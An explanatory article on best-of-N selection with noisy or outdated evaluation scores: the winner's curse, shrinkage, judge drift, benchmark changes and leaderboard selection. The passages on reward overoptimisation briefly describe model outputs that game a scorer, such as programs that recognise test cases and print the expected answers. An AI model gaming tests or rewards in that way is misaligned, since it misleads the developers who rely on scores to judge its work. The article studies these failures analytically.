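# Best-of-N selection with noisy, outdated or drifted evaluation scores

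## What selection by score involves and how scores go out of date

Selection by score is a routine step in building and running AI systems. A system produces several candidates, such as answers to a question, prompts, computer programs or saved copies of a model. A scorer gives each candidate a number, and the system keeps the one with the highest number. Drawing N candidates and keeping the top scorer is called best-of-N. The aim is to pick the candidate with the highest true quality, which is whatever the score is meant to measure, such as whether an answer is correct or a program works. Scores measure true quality imperfectly, and taking the highest one favours candidates whose scores were raised by error. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse, and this problem can grow when some of the scores are old.

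### Where selection happens

Language models write partly at random, so the same question gives different answers on different attempts. Best-of-N samples several answers and keeps the one that scores highest. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the model samples N replies to a prompt x and returns the reply y with the largest score r(x, y). Much of the method's appeal is that it takes no further training. R&D World described how Anthropic used a version of it for a published result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that a model has to fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2% of them in a single run, and 82% when Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, threw out those that broke visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick among the rest. Such a gain also depends on the scorer. More samples make it more likely that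 the pool contains a correct answer, but, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out, they do not by themselves ensure that the scorer will pick it.

Developers also use scores to filter training data. For *Marathoner* (2026), a large model, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 tasks inside each of three agent programs. The developers scored each run 1 if its result passed every unit test and 0 otherwise, kept the 40,820 runs that scored 1, and trained a smaller model on them. This kind of filter keeps many candidates instead of one, but it has the same problem, because a flawed run that passes a weak test is treated the same as a sound one and enters the training data.

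Training also produces candidates. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and then keep the one that scores best, which may not be the last.

Search loops repeat the selection step many times. Each time, the loop proposes changes to a prompt or program, scores them on a set of tasks, and adopts a change if it scores better than the incumbent, which is the current version. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), a Qwen model received its current instruction and four failures, then wrote four rewrites. Under the simplest rule, the loop adopted the best-scoring rewrite whenever it beat the incumbent on the selection items. Some loops score the incumbent only once and compare every new candidate with that stored result, called a cached score, which may stay in use for a long time.

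### What assigns the score

Three kinds of scorer do most of this work. A reward model is a model that developers train to predict which outputs people (or another AI) prefer. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe. A starting model writes two replies to each of many prompts, a person marks the better reply, and training adjusts the reward R so that the probability of preferring reply 1 to reply 0 comes out as

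1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₀)).

Two replies with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a reply whose reward is 2 higher has about an 88% chance of being preferred. All the training replies come from the starting model.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to grade an output or to choose between two. It needs no preference data of its own, so it is the easiest scorer to set up.

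A test set is a fixed collection of tasks whose outcomes a program can check, and the score is the share of tasks passed. It is often the most objective of the three, but people write the checks and can get them wrong. OpenAI audited the part of SWE-bench Verified that models most often failed, a little over a quarter of the set. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions.

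### The parts of a score

It helps to write any stored score as a sum:

score = true quality + lasting scorer error + random noise + change since the score was taken.

Everything after true quality is inflation, and it can be negative. The three error terms behave quite differently when someone measures again.

Random noise is the variation in scores when the same evaluation is repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair. A majority vote over about 11 repeats matched the 50-repeat verdict with 95% probability. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so verdicts should vary less when one answer is clearly better. Agent benchmark scores are noisy too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus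 collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run reported.

Lasting scorer error is error that the same scorer will repeat in the same way. On 21 of 29 questions, one of Yagubyan's two judges favoured whichever answer came first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a more worrying example from a production system. A prompt change left the system's precision at finding defects unchanged but raised the pass rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. Repeated scoring by the same judge would have confirmed the higher pass rate, because the judge would have favoured that vocabulary each time.

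So repetition averages out noise and leaves lasting error alone. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, put this into a formula. Take n prompts, m answers to each, and K judges drawn from a panel of J. The variance of the average score is

σ²(prompt)/n + σ²(answer)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + [σ²(judge)/K] × (J − K)/(J − 1).

The first three terms shrink as prompts or answers accumulate. The fourth, the judge term, contains neither n nor m, so only more judges reduce it. For the answers of the small model Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, the estimated variances for prompt, answer and residual are 1.530, 0.266 and 1.486. With one answer per prompt and one judge, these three together contribute about 0.04, while the judge term contributes 0.95. Doubling the number of prompts would halve the 0.04 but leave the 0.95 unchanged. Zhu and colleagues measure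 each judge against the average of a five-judge panel, so these figures exclude any error common to all five.

It seems common for scores to vary more between judges than across repeated runs of one judge. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the spread between three judges was two to four times the spread of a single judge over ten runs.

Asking a judge to score the same answer again averages out only the judge's inconsistency. Luck in which items the test set contains stays in the score until someone draws new items. Lasting error does not always lead to a wrong choice. If a scorer adds the same constant to every candidate's score, the scores are wrong but the ranking is unchanged, as Wahi notes. But the error is often larger for some candidates than for others. Acting as judge, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers 8.02 out of 10, level with the best of the five models,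 while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 5.99 and the panel as a whole ranked them last.

The last term, change since the score was taken, disappears if the current scorer rescores the candidate under current conditions and the new score replaces the old one. Averaging the two scores, the natural way to reduce noise, leaves half of that term in the result.

### Three ways a score goes stale

A score is stale when it no longer describes the candidate under the scorer or the conditions that now apply. The most obvious cause is a new scorer. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several judges grade the same machine-learning research proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced 3.1, 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. The update caused only part of that turnover, since a judge's scores also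 vary when it grades the same proposals again; Zhang and Yang put the update's own contribution at 14 percentage points. A scorer can also be replaced without its users noticing. Several vendors' model names are aliases that the vendor can point at a different model, according to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), and *Who Drifted* (2026) adds that a silent change of prompt or policy at the provider can have the same effect.

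A scorer can also go out of date without changing, because the candidates it scores have changed. Ackermann and colleagues show this in a small artificial task where the true reward is known. They fitted a reward model to samples from the starting policy (the policy is the model being trained), then trained the policy to maximise the predicted reward. The reward model was accurate near the start but became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. With language models, too, the score can keep rising while people's ratings of the replies stall or fall. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives the same warning about systems already in use.

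A score of this kind may be only seconds old, but the reward model's training data is out of date. The resulting error is part of the lasting-error term, so scoring again with the same reward model doesn't help.

Judges have the same weakness. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) held the judges fixed and compared successive versions of coding agents, with test results as the reference. The judges accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them. Correcting the comparison using the judge's error rates on the old agent's labelled outputs raised its error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, which measures how well the judge tells success from failure. Because this number is below 1, dividing by it magnifies any error peculiar to the new agent. It also magnifies sampling noise, which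 may account for part of the increase.

The remaining cause is a change in the test, whether in its items, its conditions, or how often a search has used it. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, the maintainers removed 8 tasks, fixed 19 and set a flat time limit of eight hours. Under their current version numbering, a change in the first digit means users need to run the agents again, a change in the second means they need to regrade the old runs, and a change in the third means the old scores still hold. Conditions can affect scores even when the tasks stay the same. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), one model scored 6 points higher on the same tasks when the engineers lifted the limits on computing resources. Part of the rise came from fewer crashes, but the agent also solved tasks by methods that the tighter limits had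 ruled out, so the two scores measure somewhat different things. After a similar overhaul in February 2026 raised scores significantly, Epoch AI re-evaluated key models on *SWE-bench Verified* and dropped the older results from the default graph on its page for the benchmark.

Reuse is harder to spot because no one has changed anything. A loop that keeps the versions that score well on the same few items gradually fills with versions suited to those items. With 16 items, Hu and Tang's loops ended with scores 13 to 20 points above accuracy on items the loops had never used.

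### Wrong choice and wrong number

Suppose a judge grades four candidate programs out of 100, and its grades have a standard deviation of 10 points. It graded program A last month. The provider has since moved to a stricter version, which graded B, C and D. This example uses the shift that Zhang and Yang measured between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on a small fixed set of proposals, which was 0.45 standard deviations, or 4.5 points here. The shift was 0.73 standard deviations on a larger pool, so 0.45 is a moderate choice. The other numbers are illustrative.

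| Program | True quality | Lasting error | Noise | Change since scoring | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | +2 | +1 | +4.5 | 77.5 |
| B | 74 | +2 | −1 | 0 | 75 |
| C | 68 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 72 |
| D | 71 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 73 |

A wins with 77.5. If the current judge had also graded A, with the same noise, A would have scored 73 and B would have won. Because of the one old score, the developer ends up with a program worth 70 when one worth 74 was available, and believes it is worth 77.5.

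One of these harms can occur without the other. If all four grades were a month old, each would be 4.5 points higher. B would still be the right choice and would win, but its score of 79.5 would be 5.5 points too high. Old scores of the same age are therefore safer to rank than a mixture of old and new, provided the judge changed by the same amount for every candidate. That is a strong assumption, since Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of Zhang and Yang's proposals and more lenient on the strongest third.

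The opposite case, in which the score is roughly right but the choice is wrong, can occur even when scores are up to date. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, imagines four answers with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a judge that gives all four the same grade. The system then picks at random, for an average quality of 0.74. If the shared grade were also 0.74, it would estimate that average accurately, but the chosen answer would still be 0.16 worse than the best one on average.

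An inflated score becomes a problem when someone compares it with another score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates two systems with the same true quality, one of which tries more candidates. When each system reports its best score on the same data used to pick the winner, the one that tried more candidates comes out ahead 71 to 88% of the time. Measuring each winner again on fresh items would remove that advantage, but recovering a better candidate that the search had discarded would require remeasuring the runners-up too.

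## Estimating how far the winner's score exceeds its quality

The winner's curse grows with the number of candidates and the error in their scores, and shrinks when the candidates differ in quality. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a short formula captures all three effects. In the simplest case, the candidates are equally good and luck alone determines the winner.

### The highest of N scores

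Let F(v) be the probability that a single score is v or lower. The highest of N independent scores is v or lower only if all of them are, which has probability F(v)^N (Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). For example, the best of 16 scores has a 56% chance of falling in the top 5% of the single-score distribution, compared with 5% for one score.

For standard normal scores, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of the highest is

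κ(N) = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. The integral has no simple general solution, but a computer evaluates it instantly.

| N | Expected highest score, κ(N) | √(2 ln N) | Normal quantile at 1 − 0.56/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.54 |

Many texts approximate κ(N) by √(2 ln N), which is about 60% too high at N = 4 and 21% too high at N = 100. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend against using it unless N is enormous. Their replacement, in the last column, is within about 0.05 of κ(N) for the values of N in the table.

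For scores on any other scale, the expected maximum is the mean plus κ(N) times the standard deviation, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains. Suppose 16 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a developer tests each on a separate set of 100 items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points, so the best prompt will score about 78% on average, eight points above its true accuracy by chance alone.

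### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example from decision analysis, a consultant estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the client should expect the recommended project to be worth less than its estimate. With three equally good projects, the expected shortfall is 85% of an estimate's standard deviation, and with ten it is 154%.

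The proof takes one line. Call the top scorer "winner" and the candidate with the highest true quality "best":

score(winner) − quality(winner) ≥ score(winner) − quality(best) ≥ score(best) − quality(best).

The first step holds because no candidate has higher quality than the best one, and the second because no candidate has a higher score than the winner. If scores are right on average, the last expression averages zero, so the winner's inflation averages at least zero. This holds without assuming normal distributions or independent errors.

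Equally good candidates are in a sense the worst case. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ and estimates with a standard deviation of 1, and increased the gap Δ. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in a correction that the article's figures for this were wrong because of a simulation error.

| Gap Δ | Chance of choosing the best | Disappointment, as first printed | Disappointment, corrected |
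|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

More than half of the curse remains when the best candidate wins three times out of four, but a reader of the printed numbers would think it had mostly gone. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, still reproduce the original figures.

### Reliability and shrinkage

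Smith and Winkler's remedy was to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. How far to move it depends on how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality.

Suppose true quality varies between candidates around an average μ, with standard deviation s. Each score adds an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation e. Scores then have a standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e²), and reliability is the share of their variance that comes from quality:

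r = s² / (s² + e²).

In this model, a candidate that scores d above the average has an expected quality of only r × d above it. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. Applied to the winner of N, it gives

- expected score: μ + κ(N) σ
- expected true quality: μ + κ(N) s²/σ
- expected inflation: κ(N) e²/σ.

Hu and Tang point out that this is the breeder's equation from genetics, with heritability corresponding to reliability. A farmer who breeds from the heaviest animals gets offspring that are heavier than average, but less so than their parents.

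With 16 candidates, s = e = 1 and μ = 0, half the variance in scores comes from quality, so the winner's expected score of 2.50 consists of 1.25 of quality and 1.25 of inflation. If the scores are old and the scorer has since changed in a way that would raise some candidates' scores and lower others', we can model the change as an independent drift for each candidate, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error variance then doubles, and reliability falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

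| 16 candidates, s = 1 | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scorer | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Error spread of 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Error spread of 1, plus drift of 1 | 3.06 | 1.02 | 2.04 |

The winning score goes up as the winner gets worse. Anyone watching only the top of the list would think the pool had improved.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes inflation from regret, which is the quality lost by not choosing the best candidate, and from the gap between the winner's score and the best candidate's quality. Regret and that gap add up to inflation. Without drift, regret is 1.77 − 1.25 = 0.52 and the gap is 2.50 − 1.77 = 0.73. A developer who must promise a customer some level of performance needs to know the inflation, while regret matters more to one deciding whether better scoring is worth paying for.

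The top scorer is also often not the best candidate. With two candidates and s = e = 1, the better one wins 75% of the time. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes that, for any imperfect scorer, the chance of picking the best candidate falls towards 1/N as the pool grows. The winner of a large pool can still be well above average, though. In this model the winner's expected quality always rises with N, but real scorers can do worse. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found in *From Curiosity to Caution* that accuracy rose and then fell as N grew.

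### Old and new scores in the same pool

Drift that varies randomly between candidates acts like extra noise. If the scorer has become stricter for everyone but only some of the scores are old, the old scores are too high relative to the new ones, as in the earlier example of the four graded programs.

Suppose that, again with s = e = 1, one of two candidates has a fresh score and the other has an old score from a scorer that gave scores one unit higher. The old score minus the fresh one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the candidate with the old score wins with probability Φ(1/2), or 69%, when it should win half the time.

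An old score that is one unit too high does little harm to the choice, because it mostly changes close decisions, where the two candidates are likely to be similar anyway. Reliability is one half, so a one-unit difference between two fresh scores implies an expected quality difference of half a unit. If the old score is b units too high, the chosen candidate's expected quality is φ(b/2), the height of the normal curve at b/2. This is 0.40 with no shift, 0.35 with a shift of one unit and 0.24 with a shift of two, compared with 0 for choosing at random.

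It distorts the reported score much more, raising the winner's expected score from 0.80 to 1.40 and the inflation from 0.40 to 1.04.

An old scorer that was one unit too strict would lower expected quality by exactly as much, again to 0.35. But the candidate with the old score would win only 31% of the time, and average inflation would be 0.04. A team that checked its winners against fresh measurements would find almost no inflation and might well conclude that its selection was sound.

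If the more generous scorer produced both scores, the same candidate wins, but its score exceeds its quality by one more unit than it would with fresh scores.

### When errors differ in size

So far every candidate has had the same error spread. In practice, some candidates are scored on more items or with more repeats than others, and the less precisely measured ones are overrepresented at the top of the list. With s = 1, a candidate whose error spread is 2 is about five times as likely to score above 2 as one whose error spread is 0.5, although on average they are equally good.

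In this model, each score's distance from the average is multiplied by the score's reliability before scores are compared. Suppose prompts average 70% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Prompt A gets 80% on 25 items and prompt B gets 76% on 400. A's score has a standard error of 9.2 points and a reliability of 0.16, so A's expected accuracy is 71.6%. B's score has a standard error of 2.3 points and a reliability of 0.75, so B's expected accuracy is 74.5%, which makes it the better choice despite its lower score.

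*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that choosing by shrunken scores removes the average excess of the winner's score over its quality and never lowers the expected quality of the choice. Both results depend on knowing the true distribution of quality. A developer who assumes that candidates vary more in quality than they do will shrink the scores too little and leave part of the excess.

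The same arithmetic applies to a score's age. In the example with drift, a fresh score has a reliability of 1/2 and an old one has a reliability of 1/3, so an old score must be 1.5 times as far above the average to indicate the same expected quality. This calculation accounts only for random drift. A known shift that affects all old scores equally should be subtracted first.

### When candidates share errors

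Errors that candidates share inflate the winner's score less than independent errors do. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so there is no bias. The bias is largest when the errors always oppose each other, because one estimate is always too high and that option is chosen.

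Scoring all candidates on the same items creates shared errors, because an easy set of items raises every score. In Hu and Tang's prompt-rewriting loops, 44 to 60% of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite, and the rest was shared with the other rewrites. Only a candidate's own error affects the ranking. If half of the error variance in the 16-candidate example were shared, the winner's expected score would fall from 2.50 to 2.16, its expected quality would rise from 1.25 to 1.44, and inflation would drop to 0.72.

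In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) ran one Qwen model on 4,000 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, using eight configurations that varied the prompt and the sampling temperature. They treated each configuration's accuracy on all 4,000 questions as its true accuracy and simulated the selection 20,000 times with a budget of 64 questions. The winner's score was on average 3.5 points too high when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and 21.4 points too high when each answered its own set of 8.

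Much of that gap comes from the larger number of questions per configuration, and the shared design also needs eight times as many model runs. With separate questions, the largest error among the eight configurations averaged 24.1 points in size. Using eight times as many questions should by itself reduce that by a factor of √8, to about 8.5 points, but the measured average with shared questions was 5.2. Sharing therefore helps even after allowing for the extra runs, though it accounts for only part of the gap.

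Viakhirev and colleagues also proved upper limits on inflation that hold for errors of any shape and of unequal size. If V is the sum of the candidates' error variances, the expected inflation cannot exceed

- √V × √((N − 1)/(2N)) for independent errors
- √V × (N − 1)/N for errors with no negative correlations.

For 16 candidates with an error spread of 1, these limits are 2.74 and 3.75, while the inflation for equally good candidates with independent normal errors would be 1.77. The limit for positively correlated errors is higher, even though such errors usually cause less inflation, because it must hold for some very unusual distributions. In the paper's simulated selections, the average largest error had a median of 75% of its limit with separate items and 37% with shared ones, so the limits are useful as a worst case but too loose to predict the typical error.

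### Estimating reliability from the scores

Anyone who has kept the result for every item can estimate s and e, which the formulas use. Hu and Tang start with the items on which two candidates get different results. If two candidates of similar accuracy disagree on a share q of m items, each one's own error variance is about q/(2m). Subtracting this from the variance of the candidates' scores gives an estimate of s².

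Suppose 16 prompts answer the same 100 items and average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the top one scores 79%. Any two prompts disagree on about 24% of the items. The error variance is then 0.24/200 = 0.0012, or 12 in squared percentage points. The variance of the scores is 25, which leaves 13 for real differences and a reliability of 13/25 = 0.52. The winner's expected accuracy is therefore 70 + 0.52 × 9, or about 74.7%.

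Hu and Tang checked this method on runs in which they also scored every rewrite on hundreds of other items. With 16 selection items, a winning rewrite's real advantage over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. The measured advantages were about 5 points too high on average, and shrinking them brought their average to within 0.6 points of the real average. The correction is much less reliable for a single run. With 16 items, the reliability estimate had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

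The estimate can also overstate the winner's quality. Some rewrites were very bad, and a few very bad candidates increase the variance of quality without making the leading ones easier to tell apart. The normal model then attributes too much of the winner's lead to real quality. More seriously, disagreement between items reflects only random error, so the method counts any lasting scorer error that favours some candidates as real quality. Detecting such error requires an independent measurement of true quality for at least some candidates.

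Inflation can also arise with a single candidate, if the developer adopts it only when it beats the incumbent. Hu and Tang consider a change that is harmful by exactly one standard error. Its measured gain is right on average, but when only positive measured gains are counted, it is too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors. Allowing for this filter, their model predicted the average overstatement of 72 first-round adoptions quite well. It predicted 9.0 points against a measured 9.1 with 16 items, and 3.8 against 3.2 with 64. Predictions for individual settings were less accurate, and in one the model predicted 7.0 points against a measured 12.9.

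### A measurement of prompt selection

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (preprint, August 2026) measured the bias for prompts on three text-classification tasks, with two small models from the Qwen and Llama families. It recorded whether each of 105 to 111 prompts handled each item correctly, then repeatedly drew subsets of prompts and items, varying N from 1 to 100 and the number of test items from 20 to 200. The bias grew with N and shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items. It reached 8.8 percentage points for 100 prompts and 100 items on Subj, a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

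A score on 100 items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so by the formula for equally good, independent candidates, the top score among 100 such prompts would be at most about 12.5 points too high. The measured bias is lower, as expected for prompts that differ in quality and share test items.

The preprint estimates that the whole pool behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. Its abstract says that correlation between prompts makes the bias worse than in the textbook case, but its results suggest the opposite, since a correction that assumed independent prompts overshot badly. The effective number of draws is meaningful only with the formula that produced it, so it cannot simply replace N in κ(N). Even four independent draws would give a bias of at most 5.1 points with κ(N), well short of 8.8. Using 3.5 draws in √(2 ln N) gives up to 7.9 points, which is closer, probably because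 the preprint's correction uses a bound of that type.

Prompts written by a language model had the least variety, with 2 to 4 effective draws per hundred prompts, compared with 14 to 24 for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. The preprint's working hypothesis was the opposite. Even a group of identical prompts counts as one draw, which favours small groups in this ratio, so the size of the difference is uncertain. It still seems unwise to count a hundred rewrites from the same model as a hundred separate attempts.

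### Public leaderboards

A leaderboard is a best-of-N selection whose candidates come from many developers. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, where two systems tied for first place at 79.2%. They estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high by repeatedly resampling the tasks and re-ranking the entries. The record had risen 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, so the typical improvement was smaller than the estimated inflation in the current record. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

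Assuming that the candidates are independent and equally good would again overestimate how far the winner's score exceeds its quality. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 systems. If 13 independent systems all had a true score of about 79%, the winner's score on 500 tasks would be about 3 points too high. The estimate of 0.9 is lower partly because all the systems attempt the same tasks and partly because some of them really are better. Ranking has the opposite effect at the bottom of the table, where scores tend to be too low.

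These estimates cover only entries that appear on the leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when developers test many versions and publish one. They studied Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote, and the votes determine each model's rating. The site let some companies test models privately and choose which results to publish. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the period before Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

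To show that luck alone could raise a model's rating, researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had an uncertainty of about ±21 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the higher-rated of two identical copies would be overrated by about 6 points on average. With 27 identical copies, the highest-rated would be overrated by about 22 points on average.

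A company that tests 27 variants may also find a better model, because real variants differ in quality. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Some of that 38-point gap may reflect a real difference. The variants in their simulation also differ in true skill, so the rise in the top rating comes from both better models and luckier scores. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from 10 in another, so neither figure is safe to quote.

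The argument about unequal access doesn't depend on the exact size of the excess. In another of the paper's simulations, a company with a weaker family of models overtook a stronger rival because it tested several variants and published the best, while the rival submitted only one. Readers who see only the published ratings can't correct for this, because the correction depends on how many variants each company tried.

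## Setting the number of candidates when the scorer is imperfect

Drawing more candidates always raises the winner's expected score. Whether true quality also rises depends on the scorer's errors. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, quality keeps rising with N, but more and more slowly. When quality and error have the same spread, the winner is on average 1.09 standard deviations better than a typical candidate at N = 10, 1.77 at N = 100, 2.29 at N = 1,000 and 2.72 at N = 10,000. Each step requires ten times as many candidates, so a sensible N depends mainly on the price of a candidate. With other kinds of error, quality can level off, drop back to the average or fall below it, and then a large N does harm even if candidates are free.

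### What a larger N selects

Imagine ranking every output a model might write by its score, and let u be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The winner of N has an average position of N/(N + 1). Raising N from 16 to 1,000 therefore moves the average winner from the 94th percentile to the 99.9th. If q(u) is the average true quality of outputs at position u, the winner's expected quality is

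Q(N) = ∫ q(u) · N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) shifts to the top of the ranking, and Q(N) approaches the quality of the highest-scoring outputs. The scores of those outputs can be wrong even if the scorer is accurate on nearly all outputs.

Suppose that true quality varies evenly between 0 and 1, and that the scorer ranks outputs perfectly except for one in a hundred. In one version, a bug gives these exceptions huge random scores, whatever their quality. In the other, the exceptions are worthless outputs that outscore everything else by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. An example is a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

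| N | Perfect scorer | 1% random glitches | 1% worthless exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The chance that a pool contains at least one exception rises from 4% with 4 candidates to 92% with 256. The best N is 14 with the glitches and 9 or 10 with the exploits. With the exploits, selection is worse than returning the first output once N reaches 69. The best N grows only with the square root of the exploits' rarity, so making them 100 times rarer would raise it roughly tenfold, to about 100.

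### Errors unrelated to quality

With random glitches, or any other error that is independent of quality, the expected quality of the selected candidate never falls below the average of 0.50. This is because, among candidates with the same error, the better ones score higher and are at least as likely to be selected, whatever the size of that error.

The gain from selection depends on how quickly scoring errors become rarer as they get larger. In *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, Li (2026) analyzes Gumbel noise, which has a longer upper tail than normal noise. If quality is normal with standard deviation s and the noise has scale b, the winner's expected quality levels off at s²/b above the average as candidates are added. When the noise and quality have the same standard deviation, this ceiling is 1.28s. With normal noise of the same standard deviation, about 18 candidates would be enough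 to pass it.

If the errors have even longer tails, the gain can vanish. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. An extreme score then almost certainly results from an extreme error, so it is hardly any evidence of quality.

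Li points out that this theorem is about all candidates above a threshold, not the best of N. Li expects the same result for best-of-N but doesn't prove it. The missing step seems short. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random candidate from among those that score higher. The runner-up's score passes any threshold as N grows, so the winner's expected quality must return to the average too.

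Kwa and colleagues also proved that average quality above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that quality has no upper limit and the error is independent of quality and has a thin enough tail. One of their examples shows that independence is essential. Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer is exact for very good and very bad candidates but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to everything within one standard deviation of the average. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre candidates, because the noise produces extreme scores much more often than real quality does. Average quality therefore approaches a finite limit. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better mediocre candidates are still more likely to get the highest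 scores.

Scores from real reward models seem to have fairly thin tails. Kwa and colleagues had the reward model Starling 7B score 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and the scores looked roughly normal. A smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked normal, though Starling's scores for such strings were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings reached only 2.24, while ordinary output averaged 0.33. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out rare failures. Such failures matter less for best-of-N than for training, because a pool of 100 candidates is unlikely to contain a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

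If tails are thin, something else must explain the measured declines. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is dependence between error and quality, where the features that earn undeserved reward also make outputs worse. The exploits in the table are an extreme case of this.

### The winner's curse and overoptimisation

The winner's curse and reward overoptimisation often occur together, but they are different problems. The winner's curse makes the winner's reported score too high, though the winner may still be the best choice available. Overoptimisation makes the choice itself worse as N grows. Independent, normally distributed error causes only the winner's curse.

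People often call both Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used an existing classification to separate them. In the regressional form, which the shrinkage formula assumes, the score is quality plus independent noise. In the extremal form, selection reaches outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the relation between score and quality no longer holds. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to prefer length, and a large pool will then contain answers that are much too long.

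Gao and colleagues reasoned that simple regressional error could never make quality fall as the score rises. They did observe such falls, and they attributed them mainly to extremal error.

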